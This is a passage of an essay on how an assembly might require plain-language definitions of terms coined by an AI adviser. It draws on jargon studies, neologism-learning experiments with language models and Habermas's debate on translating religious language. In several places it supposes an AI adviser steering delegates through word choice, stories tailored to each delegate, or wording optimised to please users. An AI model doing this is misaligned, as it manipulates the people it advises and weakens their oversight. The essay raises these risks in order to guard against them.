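Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. The effect also appeared with invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", so people don't need to recognise the term.

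An AI-introduced term could easily work this way. Suppose the adviser tells the delegates that the widower never regrets his treatment "because the drug is a tavel". That sounds like a discovery about the drug. When the definition replaces the word, the sentence becomes "He never regrets the treatment because it is one that he approves of at every later time, but only because he received it." The first half of the definition repeats the fact that needed explaining, and the second half doesn't explain how the drug produces his approval. The finding that people give credit to words they don't understand is probably the best experimental argument for the translation requirement.

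The researchers also found a simple way to reduce the appeal of jargon, which was to ask people to write their own explanations. They had 512 people rate circular explanations and then explain the same things in writing. Afterwards, satisfaction with the versions containing jargon fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain versions rose slightly. In a subsample of people who made a serious attempt, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. Delegates could explain a new term in their own words before they rely on it. Doing so makes them more likely to forget that the idea came from the adviser, so the assembly should log its origin first.

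### Does plain language make people overconfident?

Lisa Scharrer and colleagues have studied what they call the easiness effect, in which people who find a scientific text easy to follow overrate their ability to judge its claims. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) describes their 2012 experiment, which is the closest to the requirement for plain-language definitions. Laypeople read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. Readers of the translated version agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to ask an expert.

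The group used real articles for *When science becomes too easy*. Fradera (2017) reports in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* that 73 German participants each read four of them to advise an imaginary friend on questions such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Two came from sources for experts and two from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*. The popular articles had the same three effects as the translated texts. But popular articles leave out detail as well as jargon, so the simpler vocabulary may not have caused these effects.

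The 2021 study tested 43 students in Germany who firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Easy wording affected their judgement only of claims that fitted this belief. If delegates react similarly, a clear definition could make people more confident in claims about memory drugs that they already agreed with, and have little effect on people who disagreed.

Other results conflict with these. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* reports an online experiment with 1,192 people that didn't reproduce the harmful effects of avoiding jargon. Avoiding jargon also improved readers' opinions of the author's integrity and goodwill. Jonas and Kerwer found that a text's easiness didn't affect how trustworthy people considered it. In contrast, a team in Cologne found that simpler video summaries of research improved comprehension but also made viewers more confident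 that they could evaluate the study themselves, according to the German science news service idw. The experiment with the largest sample of these found no harm, so the easiness effect may be weaker or less dependable than the early experiments suggested.

Greater confidence isn't always a mistake. Scharrer's group often used invented claims so that no reader would have prior beliefs about them. Those experiments can show that readers became more confident, but not that their judgements became less accurate.

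A definition also differs from a medical claim, because a delegate who understands the definition of "tavel" knows what the word means and needs no expert to confirm it. But she may then feel that she also knows whether tavels damage memory, when she doesn't. In the group's experiments, telling readers that a topic was complex or disputed reduced the effect without removing it. An assembly could similarly list the unanswered factual questions under each definition.

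### Plain versions that change the meaning

Stetson University's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors read testimony containing either technical terms or ordinary substitutes, then decided whether the defendant was guilty. The wording changed how they judged him.

The two transcripts differed slightly in meaning, although Stetson University treats them as identical in content. "Fraudulent conveyances" became "debt transfers", which doesn't imply fraud, and "embezzlement" became "theft", which leaves out the abuse of a position of trust. The jurors' judgements may therefore have differed partly because the meaning changed, and not only because one version was easier to read. An assembly that compares a term with its definition has to rule out a difference in meaning before it attributes a difference in judgements to the term's wording.

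Language models make a related mistake when they leave out qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse. All ten models came out before May 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

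Omissions matter more in definitions than in summaries. A summary has to leave something out, but a definition can be wrong because one condition is missing. If an AI shortened the definition of "tavel" to "a treatment that the patient approves of at every later time", the result would read well but would wrongly include the migraine cure. Delegates checking a shortened definition should therefore compare it with the original condition by condition and, for each missing condition, look for a case it would have excluded.

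### Asking a model to define a word it has learned

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues at Google DeepMind taught a language model a new word without defining it, then asked the model for a definition.

1. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add one new word and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
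2. They prepare 2,100 examples. In each one, a question ends with a request for an answer of the new kind, and the reply has a certain feature, such as being one sentence long.
3. They adjust the numbers for the new word until the model tends to give replies with that feature.
4. They ask the model twelve questions about the word, and a second model condenses its answers into a single instruction.
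5. They put this instruction in place of the word and check whether the replies still have the feature.

The model was Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. It never saw a description of the features during this training, so it had to work out a definition from the effect of the examples. The researchers scored each result as

$$\frac{x - b}{t - b}$$

where $x$ measures the feature in the replies, $b$ measures it in the model's normal replies and $t$ in the training examples. A score of 0% means no change from normal, and 100% means that the replies match the examples. The table also shows the best result from asking the model for one-word synonyms.

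| Feature of the replies | New word | Definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Definitions of a sentence or more did nearly as well as the new words, and the gap is due to one bad result, in the row for "like". Without that row, the definitions average 92% and the new words 90%. Single synonyms did much worse, which is a reason for an assembly to ask for full definitions rather than the nearest familiar word.

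The model could use the word for "like" almost perfectly, but its definition mostly failed. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even the 32% didn't come from the model's description of the word. The second model may have relied on how often "like" appeared in the answers. An adviser might similarly apply a term consistently without being able to explain how.

The definition for wrong answers has the opposite problem, because its score is too high. It was an instruction to be either enthusiastic and slightly confused or completely unhelpful, with a suggestion to reply with one random word. Most people would read that as describing nonsense rather than incorrect answers. It scored 127% because the researchers rated only how wrong the replies were, and nonsense is also very wrong, so the rating couldn't distinguish nonsense from incorrect answers.

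When the researchers asked the small model for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking the model for "a lack answer" shortened its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this style, the model named three ingredients and added "Repeat." The same wording shortened replies from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

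Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words such as "lack", which matched a new word associated with terse answers. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that directly requesting a single sentence didn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" fitted the new word better than the obvious English description did. Other synonyms were weaker, such as "unrivaled" for flattery and "tiny" for wrong answers.

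An assembly therefore can't rely on a second AI to approve a definition, because two models may agree on a reading of a word that no human shares. Hewitt also admits that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned. People already understand all seven features in the table, so the researchers could recognise an odd definition. If a concept had been alien to people, the researchers would have had nothing to compare its definition with.

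### Learning from examples

The team also taught the model a word for replies that Gemini would have considered more probable than a reference answer, a feature with no everyday name. The model produced such replies 67% of the time when given the trained word, but only 28% of the time when given five examples in the prompt instead. So a few examples may not be enough to convey an unfamiliar concept, even when thousands are.

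People can sometimes learn a machine's concept from examples alone, at least in a field they have mastered. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did so.

Delegates are in a weaker position than the grandmasters in the chess study. A grandmaster already understands almost everything on the board except the new pattern, and can work out why a move is strong because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A delegate given a list of treatments the adviser has marked as tavels has no such goal to reason from. The chess study also used typical positions, whereas an assembly will mostly argue about borderline cases. For terms that people can learn only from examples, the glossary should therefore include near misses and indicate how close each came to qualifying.

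### What a name adds

A name might help people learn a category even if it adds no new information. Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland reported this in 2007, and *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'* (Kaicher, 2025) describes and repeats their study. Participants imagined exploring a planet where they should approach one kind of alien and avoid another. The two kinds differed slightly in the shape of their heads and bases. After each choice, a bell or buzzer indicated whether it was right. Some participants then also saw or heard a made-up name for that kind of alien, "leebish" or "grecious".

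The names gave no extra information, because the bell or buzzer had already shown which kind each alien was. Even so, the students who got names learned faster. Another group saw each alien move to the side of the planet where it supposedly lived, and this didn't help. The result suggests that words can help people learn categories in a way other cues may not, and that the word "tavel" might change how delegates sort treatments even if they already had the definition.

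Kaicher's repeat doesn't support this, because people who got names didn't learn any faster than those who got none. She tested 76 American adults online, 19 in each of four groups. People who heard the names were right 8.5 percentage points more often than people who read them, but not significantly more often than people who got no names. Kaicher calls this a partial replication because the groups differed overall. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning*, treat the main result as a failure to replicate.

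The statistics in the 2025 report need some caution because the analysis treated each person's nine rounds as if they came from nine different people. This exaggerates the evidence for differences between groups, such as the one between heard and written names. It also makes a difference in learning speed harder to detect, so the failure to find one is weaker evidence of no difference than it seems.

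Names may help or hinder learning. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* presents a computer model in which a name makes the learner expect a certain kind of category. The name speeds up learning if the category is of that kind and slows it down otherwise. For instance, delegates may expect everything called a "tavel" to be bad in the same way, and then take longer to see that the widower's drug and the deluded man's treatment differ.

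There is better evidence that having words for the features that define a category helps people learn it. In seven experiments with colours and shapes, people learned categories faster and more accurately when English had easy names for the relevant features. The rule "it depends on redness" is easier to consider than "it depends on that pinkish-purple colour". If the same is true of abstract concepts, a definition in familiar words could help delegates more than the new word does.

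### The substitution test

These studies suggest that a translation should count as adequate if people who have only the definition sort new cases the same way as people who use the term. Hewitt and colleagues' fifth step is a version of this test for machines. Satisfaction and ease of reading are poor substitutes, since a delegate can be happy with a definition that she would misapply.

An assembly could run the test in four steps.

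1. Someone who didn't write the definition collects cases that played no part in writing it.
2. Users of the term sort the cases. At first the adviser is the only user, so it has to submit its answers before anyone else does.
3. People who have never met the term receive the definition, without the word, and sort the same cases.
4. Another group sorts them with only a vague hint, such as "There is something unusual about the patient's approval". Their answers show how much people can get right by guessing.

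The score works like the one for the model's definitions. Let $u$ be how often users agree with one another, $d$ how often readers of the definition agree with users, and $g$ how often the guessers do. The definition then conveys

$$\frac{d-g}{u-g}$$

of what it could. If users agree on 90% of cases, readers of the definition match them on 80% and guessers on 60%, the definition scores two-thirds. When the adviser is the only user, $u$ is how often it gives the same answer on different days. If $u$ is no higher than $g$, the term has no stable meaning for a definition to convey.

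If a definition gives the wrong answer in one case out of twenty, a test with a dozen random cases will miss the fault 54% of the time, because $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$. It is better to look for difficult cases on purpose, and to ask people who dislike the definition to supply some of them.

The pattern of errors shows what to fix. If readers of the definition disagree with one another, its wording is probably vague. If they agree with one another but not with the people who use the term, either the definition is missing something or the usage has changed. The usage of "tavel" changed when delegates began to use it as a criticism and stopped applying it to the deluded man's treatment. The assembly then has to decide whether to change the definition or the usage.

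Some of the cases should be imaginary. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may apply to exactly the same animals, although they mean different things. If they do, only an invented animal, such as one with a heart and no kidneys, can reveal the difference.

The test doesn't detect slant. The definition of "tavel" that uses "wins" and the one that uses "manufactures" would get the same score, since they pick out the same treatments. To find out whether the wording sways people, the assembly would have to compare votes, as the jury researchers compared verdicts. Both versions should pass the substitution test first, or the assembly could mistake a change of meaning for the influence of a word.

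## What does the dispute over translating religious language show?

A definition can pass the substitution test and still leave readers unmoved by something that the term's users care about deeply. Political philosophers have argued for decades about this kind of loss, because many of them think religious citizens should put their political arguments into words that everyone else can accept. Much of the dispute is about fairness to believers and which beliefs a law may rest on, which matters less for AI-introduced terms. The rest is about what translation can preserve, which applies directly to these terms.

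### Who has to translate, and when

Suppose a nurse opposes a bill that would permit research on human embryos, because she believes that God made people in his image. If the bill fails, the existing ban will still apply to citizens who don't believe in God.

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the philosopher John Rawls (1997) set a condition on such arguments that he called the proviso. Citizens may bring a comprehensive doctrine, meaning a religious or philosophical outlook on life as a whole, into political debate at any time. In due course, though, there must also be political reasons that are enough to support the same policy without the doctrine. So the nurse may quote Genesis today if an argument from equal rights, say, follows later. The philosopher Robert Audi is stricter. He thinks she shouldn't campaign unless she already has an adequate secular reason and is willing to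 offer it.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Religion in the Public Sphere*, moves the duty from citizens to institutions. The nurse may argue in religious language without giving a second set of reasons. But an "institutional threshold" separates public debate from parliaments, courts, ministries and administrations, and beyond it only reasons in generally accessible language count. If a member of parliament quotes Genesis in the chamber, the presiding officer should be able to strike the remark from the minutes. People therefore have to translate a religious argument before it reaches parliament.

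Non-religious citizens share this work. They have to allow that the nurse may be saying something true, and help find words for it that others can accept. Habermas thinks it would be unfair to leave all of it to believers. He also thinks secular citizens could benefit, because religious speech may express moral intuitions of their own that they have lost sight of.

Cooke (2006), in *Salvaging and secularizing the semantic contents of religion*, explains that reasons are "accessible" only if everyone could come to accept them through argument. This is a stricter standard than being understandable, since an atheist understands the nurse's argument but thinks she is wrong. Under the translation requirement for AI-introduced terms, people only have to understand a term, so her argument would satisfy it without any change.

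### "Image of God" and "sin"

Habermas's example of a successful translation is the biblical idea that God made people in his image, which became the principle that all people have the same dignity and deserve unconditional respect. According to Gleason's *From Jürgen Habermas to George Lindbeck*, this translation assumes that the religious and secular phrases name the same moral intuition, and that the secular phrase makes it available to people outside the faith.

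The translation works well for many questions. Someone who condemns slavery because God made slaves and owners alike in his image can reach the same verdict from equal dignity. The translation helps the nurse less. In his 2001 speech *Faith and knowledge*, Habermas said that Christians who claimed basic rights for embryos were trying, perhaps prematurely, to translate the phrase about God's image into the language of the constitution. The principle that all people have equal dignity doesn't settle whether an embryo counts as a person, so a believer and an atheist could agree about every adult and still disagree about the embryo.

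In the speech, Habermas also draws a different idea from the phrase. People who bear God's image are also God's creatures, and God is so different from them that God can form them without taking away their freedom. A person who chose another's genes to suit his own preferences would be taking God's place, though he is only the other's equal. Habermas asks whether that would destroy the freedom that equals have towards one another. Few people would find this worry in the words "equal dignity". A translation made to answer one question can leave out ideas that matter for another, so an assembly should keep the original wording and examples even after it has a good definition.

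The secular word also had to change. To a Roman, *dignitas* mostly meant the rank that set some men above others, so "equal dignity" would have sounded odd. Habermas points out that words such as "autonomy" and "solidarity" also took on Jewish and Christian meanings, and Habermas (2016) said that the long process of turning biblical images into concepts profoundly changed philosophy. The base vocabulary in an assembly could shift in the same way. After months of discussing tavels, delegates might hesitate to say anyone "approves" of a treatment that has changed her mind. But the definition of "tavel" depends on their using "approves" as they did before.

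Habermas's example of a failed translation is "sin". The English version of his speech says, "When sin turned into guilt, something was lost." The translation that Gleason quotes has "culpability" instead of "guilt". The German text, published by the Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels (2001), has *Schuld*, which can mean guilt, culpability or debt.

That text explains the loss. People who want forgiveness often also wish they could undo the harm, which is impossible. Humans cannot repair the wrong done to innocent people who were tortured and murdered. Believers could hope for resurrection, and losing that hope leaves a noticeable emptiness. Habermas adds that secular language still lacks an adequate concept for the difference between the morally wrong and the profoundly evil.

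"Sin" can nevertheless be defined in ordinary words as an act that breaks God's commands. An atheist can understand this definition, and can also understand that believers hope God will forgive the act and put right the harm. That hope is lost in translation because Habermas needs a replacement that an atheist could sincerely use, and "culpability" doesn't imply that harm to the dead can be put right. So the translation largely loses a belief, which better wording couldn't have preserved. A glossary can avoid this loss because an entry can describe what users of a term believe without asking readers to agree.

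Two examples are weak evidence, especially when the person who proposes the rule also judges whether they succeeded. We can also learn little from them about alien concepts. Habermas expects translation to work because secular people already have the intuition and need only a new name for it, but people may have no intuition that matches an AI system's concept.

### Words that belong to a practice

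In *The Nature of Doctrine* (1984), the theologian George Lindbeck describes a religion as a framework that people learn and then experience the world through. He thought that even religious words don't express a separate underlying intuition. As Gleason presents this view, "sin" gets its meaning from its place among ideas such as grace and judgement, the stories of the fall and the crucifixion, and the practice of confessing and being told one is forgiven.

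Gleason is mainly concerned with what this implies for motivation. Habermas turned to religion because he feared that market thinking was weakening citizens' sense of obligation to one another, so he needs translations that move people to act. If "sin" moves believers because they regularly confess, a secular word with no comparable practice may not move anyone. Habermas concedes that rational morality motivates people only weakly. Translation is also hardest where it would be most useful, because the translator has less to build on when a society is less familiar with an intuition.

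One reply is that secular societies have inherited much from religious ones. Lindbeck accepted that attitudes can outlast the rituals that formed them, and Gleason infers that a translation can succeed where enough of the old background survives. The translation could also stop working as that background fades. Habermas also replies that Martin Luther King's listeners understood him whether or not they were religious. But they were listening to the religious speech itself, so the example supports allowing religious language in public debate. It doesn't show whether a secular version of King's speeches would have had the same effect.

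Lindbeck is more convincing about the force of religious terms than about their meaning. One glossary entry can describe a group of connected terms, as it could for "phlogiston" and the terms related to it. After reading such an entry on sin, grace and confession, an outsider could probably tell what believers would call a sin in most ordinary cases, but she still wouldn't feel any need to confess.

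Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), argues that people who want to understand another tradition have to learn its language as a "second first language", living in it as a child does instead of matching its phrases with their own. Kuhn made a similar distinction between learning a language and translating it. One of MacIntyre's examples is the city in the north of Ireland called Doire Columcille in Irish and Londonderry in English. The Irish name means St Columba's oak grove, and people who use it place the city in a history that goes back to the sixth century. The English name dates from an English settlement in the seventeenth century, and people who use it take the settlement's legitimacy for granted. Someone who has learned both languages this way can see that neither name translates the other, which a person relying on a dictionary may miss.

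An English speaker can nevertheless learn from a few sentences what each name presupposes, and the translation rule requires only that. MacIntyre's argument is a greater challenge when people have to judge between traditions. He thinks a tradition can run into problems that it can't solve by its own standards. Members who have learned a rival tradition from the inside may find that it solves those problems and explains why their own tradition couldn't. They then have a good reason to change their minds, but only people fluent in both traditions can make the comparison.

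Becoming fluent in new terms may change a person. The sociologist Craig Calhoun argues in The Immanent Frame's *Translation and transformation* that people who disagree about basic questions often can't understand each other until at least one side has changed, and that this change isn't entirely rational. A delegate who spent six months thinking in the adviser's terms might understand them better than anyone who had only read the glossary, but she might also be judging the terms by values she had picked up from them. The assembly would need to hear both from her and from delegates who hadn't adopted the terms.

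### Stories and settled assumptions

Religions offer inspiring examples as well as claims and concepts. *Translating Truth* (Cooke, 2013) considers these examples rather than propositions such as "God made people in his image". In Orhan Pamuk's novel *My Name Is Red*, a master painter in Istanbul in the 1590s finds the golden needle with which the great Bihzad supposedly blinded himself, and smiles as he uses it on his own eyes. These painters worked to honour God, and they saw blindness as God's gift to masters who no longer needed eyes to paint. Those reasons are easy to state, but few people will admire the act after reading a summary of them.

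A contrasting example is Margot Käßmann, who led Germany's Protestant church. In February 2010, police caught her driving through a red light while well over the legal alcohol limit. She resigned four days later and made no excuses. Cooke expects most readers to see why journalists called her response exemplary, because they already share the ideas about responsibility behind it. Cooke thinks translation is possible for Bihzad too, because Pamuk's novel helps outsiders see him as the painter does, at least in part. But the translator has to recreate an experience for a new audience, which takes more than rewording.

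Cooke had earlier given a reason for this in a 2006 paper. She wrote that religious images move believers because believers think the way of life the images show is truly good and that human effort can bring it closer. A secular version would have to give people other grounds for both beliefs.

Definitions do have this limit, but an assembly shouldn't ask its AI adviser to make up for it. An adviser told to recreate the experience behind "tavel" would write moving stories about widowers, perhaps a different one for each delegate. Delegates who found the stories powerful would have learned about the adviser's skill as a writer, but not necessarily about memory drugs.

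Cooke, in *Transcendence in Postmetaphysical Thinking*, also objects that Habermas's translators learn only on their own terms. Suppose a utilitarian and a Catholic discuss whether couples of any gender should be able to marry, and come to agree that they should. The utilitarian has not had to reconsider the view that happiness makes a moral rule valid, nor the Catholic the view that church teaching does. Cooke argues that Habermas similarly takes over religious ideas while treating as settled his own view that a moral rule is valid if everyone could agree to it in an ideal discussion.

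The same thing could happen to an AI-introduced term. The adviser might introduce a concept to argue that the assembly cares too much about whether patients approve. If the delegates then define the concept as a special kind of approval, their definition leaves out that argument. Existing words can express it, for example as "Whether the patient approves is the wrong question," so the glossary entry should state any familiar assumption that the concept disputes.

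### Fairness to believers

Nicholas Wolterstorff, an American philosopher, objects that many believers feel obliged to base their decisions about justice on their religious convictions, so a rule requiring them to have independent secular reasons would require them to act against their faith. Habermas finds this objection persuasive for ordinary citizens, so he applies his rule only to people who hold or seek public office.

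Wolterstorff would drop the rule for them too. Habermas replies that a religious majority could then pass laws for reasons the minority cannot assess by its own standards, and that majority rule would become repression. This is a strong reply, because a law binds even people who reject the reasons for it. But it also applies to non-religious outlooks. Wolterstorff observes that people easily recognize a religious reason but usually don't notice a comprehensive secular perspective.

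Calhoun (2005), in *Religion, Secularism, and Public Reason*, likewise argues that secular reasons depend on culture and belief, and would ask non-religious speakers to explain the assumptions behind their arguments. He also wonders whether parliaments need to strike out religious remarks, or whether Habermas is generalising from a European style of secularism.

Cristina Lafont argues that Habermas's rule is unfair to secular citizens. Believers may say whatever they sincerely think in public debate, but an atheist who sincerely thinks religious claims contain no truth would have to keep that to herself, because Habermas asks her not to rule out their truth in advance. Lafont would let everyone argue from the reasons they actually hold, as long as they answer objections that the policy they favor fails to treat citizens as free and equal. Habermas can reply that believers have also had to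 adjust to rival faiths, modern science and the priority of secular reasons in politics. He admits a state can't force either side to adopt the attitudes his rule depends on.

Cooke has a different objection, which concerns political freedom. For Habermas, citizens are free under a law if they can see themselves as its authors, which requires being able to see for themselves that the reasons for it are good. Cooke argues that if those reasons leave out everything a believer thinks makes a law valid, she can accept it only as a workable compromise. This view seems too pessimistic where a good translation exists. The nurse can support a law against slavery both because of equal dignity and because of Genesis. Cooke's point is stronger in the embryo debate, where the translation doesn't capture the nurse's reason.

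Cooke would therefore exclude authoritarian claims, rather than religious ones, from lawmaking. By authoritarian claims, she means claims that their speakers place beyond criticism. A member of parliament could cite a religious experience as evidence if she was willing to defend her conclusion against objections. Cooke accepts that this rule may be harder to enforce than Habermas's.

### Applying the dispute to AI-introduced terms

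The threshold between free discussion and binding decisions also works well for AI-introduced terms. Clause 12 will bind doctors and patients who never attended the assembly and have never heard of a tavel. They need to be able to read the clause and challenge it. A delegate who uses a half-explained word in a debate does much less harm, because others can ask what she means.

Striking remarks from the minutes would not suit AI-introduced terms, because it would remove the evidence of where an argument came from, which a provenance record exists to keep. An assembly can decline to treat "the adviser suggested it" as a reason for a clause and still record that the adviser did. Cooke's ban on authoritarian claims would usefully stop a delegate from defending a clause by saying that the adviser knows best and nobody is in a position to question it.

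Shared translation also applies here, though for a different reason. Secular citizens help believers out of fairness, while delegates should help define the adviser's terms because an adviser that wrote every definition alone would control what the words mean. According to the German text of the 2001 speech, secular majorities should treat believers' objections as a kind of delaying veto and consider what they can learn from them before deciding a question that touches on believers' convictions. Similarly, if the widower's daughter says that the definition of "tavel" doesn't fit what happened to her father, the assembly could postpone the vote until someone has looked into it.

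The arguments about fairness mostly don't apply to the AI adviser. Wolterstorff, Lafont and Cooke argue on behalf of citizens who have an equal share in making the laws and have to live under them. An AI adviser has no such share unless people decide to give it one, so these arguments don't show that requiring it to define its terms is unfair to it.

People can build part of their identity around a chatbot's vocabulary, as some of the Reddit users who wrote about "the Spiral" seem to have done. If one of them joined a deliberation and could express her convictions only in those words, she would have the same claim to a hearing as the nurse. An assembly that let her speak freely and helped her translate would treat her fairly, even if it had serious doubts about where the words came from.

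Religious concepts also have a history that a newly coined term lacks. Over many centuries, people have lived by the idea of sin, argued about it, and written down what was wrong with it. That history gives secular citizens some reason to expect that a religious argument may contain an insight worth translating, though it doesn't make the idea true. When the adviser coins a word in January, delegates can rely only on the adviser's past record and their own judgement.

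A company could train an AI adviser to do something close to testing a thousand versions of a word overnight and keeping the one that wins the most agreement. It might do so by accident if it rewarded the adviser whenever users were pleased. Preachers also adapt to their audiences, and faiths that attract converts tend to spread, but religious traditions weren't produced by a system that someone could optimise in this way. Habermas asks secular citizens to approach religious speech with an open mind. Delegates can approach an AI-introduced term the same way, but if they find it compelling, they should ask whether the adviser chose it for that effect.

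## Where would the two requirements fail in use, and which versions do better?

An AI adviser's vocabulary could still influence an assembly's decisions even if the assembly followed both requirements exactly. The adviser may write the definitions itself, give familiar words new meanings, or coin so many terms that nobody reads the entries. Each of these problems can be partly fixed. The best arrangement is probably to allow new terms provisionally but require a full definition before any binding vote.

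### When the adviser writes the definition

The adviser can define "tavel" faster than anyone else, and a busy assembly will be tempted to accept the adviser's wording. Doing so would give the adviser a second chance to influence the delegates, because whoever writes a definition chooses which features to mention.

A good fix is to have independent writers produce rival definitions. The adviser first submits its verdicts on a set of cases. Two writers, who haven't seen the adviser's definition or each other's, then each write a definition that fits those verdicts. Suppose the first writer gives the same condition as the adviser, that the patient approves only because of the treatment, while the second writes that a tavel takes away the patient's reasons for objecting. Both definitions fit the widower's case. They give different results for a deaf man who had no interest in hearing, received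 an implant anyway and now loves music. The first definition counts the implant as a tavel because he approves only as a result of it. The second doesn't, because the implant gave him new reasons without taking any away. The delegates can then see that the adviser's definition doesn't distinguish gaining an ability from losing one, and ask whether it should.

There is indirect evidence that rival accounts help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics. Each person chose between two statements, then read or took part in an exchange with an AI and chose again. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, there was no real change (51.3% to 48.8%).

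Guessing the second time would have produced 8.7 points of the 16.3-point gain, because guesses would have been right half the time. Panels that combined their members' answers by weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. These questions also had correct answers, whereas two good definitions of a new term can differ on what the term covers.

The writers should differ in outlook. Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges deliberated, those in the minority switched sides more often if they had started out right than if they had started out wrong. In diverse panels the pattern reversed.

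A challenge to a definition should also affect the claims that rest on it. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built a debate system for AI agents that does this. Each agent lists its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims separately, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. Nothing may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on:

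$$s_v \le \min_{u \in \text{dep}(v)} s_u$$

If cross-examination lowers the strength of the definition of "tavel" to 0.6, a finding that half of all memory drugs are tavels can't stay above 0.6, and neither can a claim based on that finding. The agents choose the strengths themselves, so an assembly shouldn't rely on the numbers. But it could copy the links and flag every claim that relies on a challenged definition.

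### Official definitions and everyday meanings

Suppose the adviser had called tavels "welcome treatments" and given the phrase the same definition. A delegate then tells voters that the state should pay for welcome treatments. Most voters will assume that the patients wanted them. If someone objects that the widower might have refused his drug, the delegate can answer that the glossary definition doesn't cover what patients wanted beforehand.

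In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that many terms used by AI researchers and companies have several related meanings (polysemy), and that the people using them benefit from more than one of those meanings. "Agent", for example, suggests something with intentions of its own, but when a critic objects, people who use the word can say they mean only a program that calls a language model in a loop. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting". They don't think it requires an intention to mislead, since speakers can foresee how the public will take a familiar word. They support their argument with examples, but didn't measure what audiences believed.

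If they are right, a definition alone won't solve the problem. They argue that scare quotes, caveats and footnotes don't remove the risk, and a glossary entry is much like a footnote. They prefer a new word with no associations. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott similarly advised programmers to give part of a program a label like "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND", and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something.

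The paper ends with a table that translates 21 terms into literal descriptions. Some entries are useful, such as "weighted similarity operations" for "attention". Others assume answers to disputed research questions, which readers who rely on the table would then take as settled. For example, the entry for "introspection" states that a model does not access its own internal states, but the paper itself reports that researchers use the word for cases where a model knows something about itself that an outside model can't work out.

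Other entries are careless. The one for "alignment" adds that a bug or design defect would be a simpler description, but that fits misalignment. The one for "hallucination" describes output that diverges from the training distribution, though the paper explains earlier that an invented citation is a likely output given that distribution. Even "glosslighting" gets some of its force from "gaslighting", and the paper explains the difference in a footnote. These examples suggest that people who are alert to the problem of loaded words still put their own opinions into definitions, so they need rival writers as much as an AI adviser does. The examples don't refute the argument about loaded words.

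An assembly can test a name before adopting it. It could ask people what "welcome treatment" suggests to them, show them the definition, and then ask what they would infer about a patient who received it. If they still infer that the patient wanted the treatment, the assembly should change the name. "Tavel" would pass this test because it has no everyday meaning. But meaningless names are hard to remember, and a clause with ten of them would be unreadable.

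### Restating a dispute without the word

The translation requirement covers old words with new meanings, but delegates may not notice a persuasive definition of a word like "consent". They need a procedure they can apply to any word.

*Verbal Disputes* (2011), by David Chalmers, starts with a puzzle from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

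It is often hard to say exactly what a word means, so Chalmers suggests a method that doesn't depend on it.

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

Suppose two delegates disagree about whether a man "consented" to a drug if he refused it, was given it anyway, and was later glad. The chair bans the word. The delegates agree that he said no beforehand and is glad now, but they still disagree about whether doctors should be allowed to treat someone who says no if he will be glad later. Arguing about the word "consent" had obscured this question, which is the one the assembly has to decide.

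Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) recommends much the same exercise, named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one says that the fall causes vibrations in the air and the other says that nobody hears anything, and both are right.

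He also points out that a shared word can hide disagreement. A group of futurists who all expect "artificial intelligence" within thirty years may discover that their expectations are very different once they have to describe what they will see. So an assembly should try the exercise on clauses that everyone supports, as well as on disputed ones, because delegates who unanimously back "the patient's consent" may have different laws in mind.

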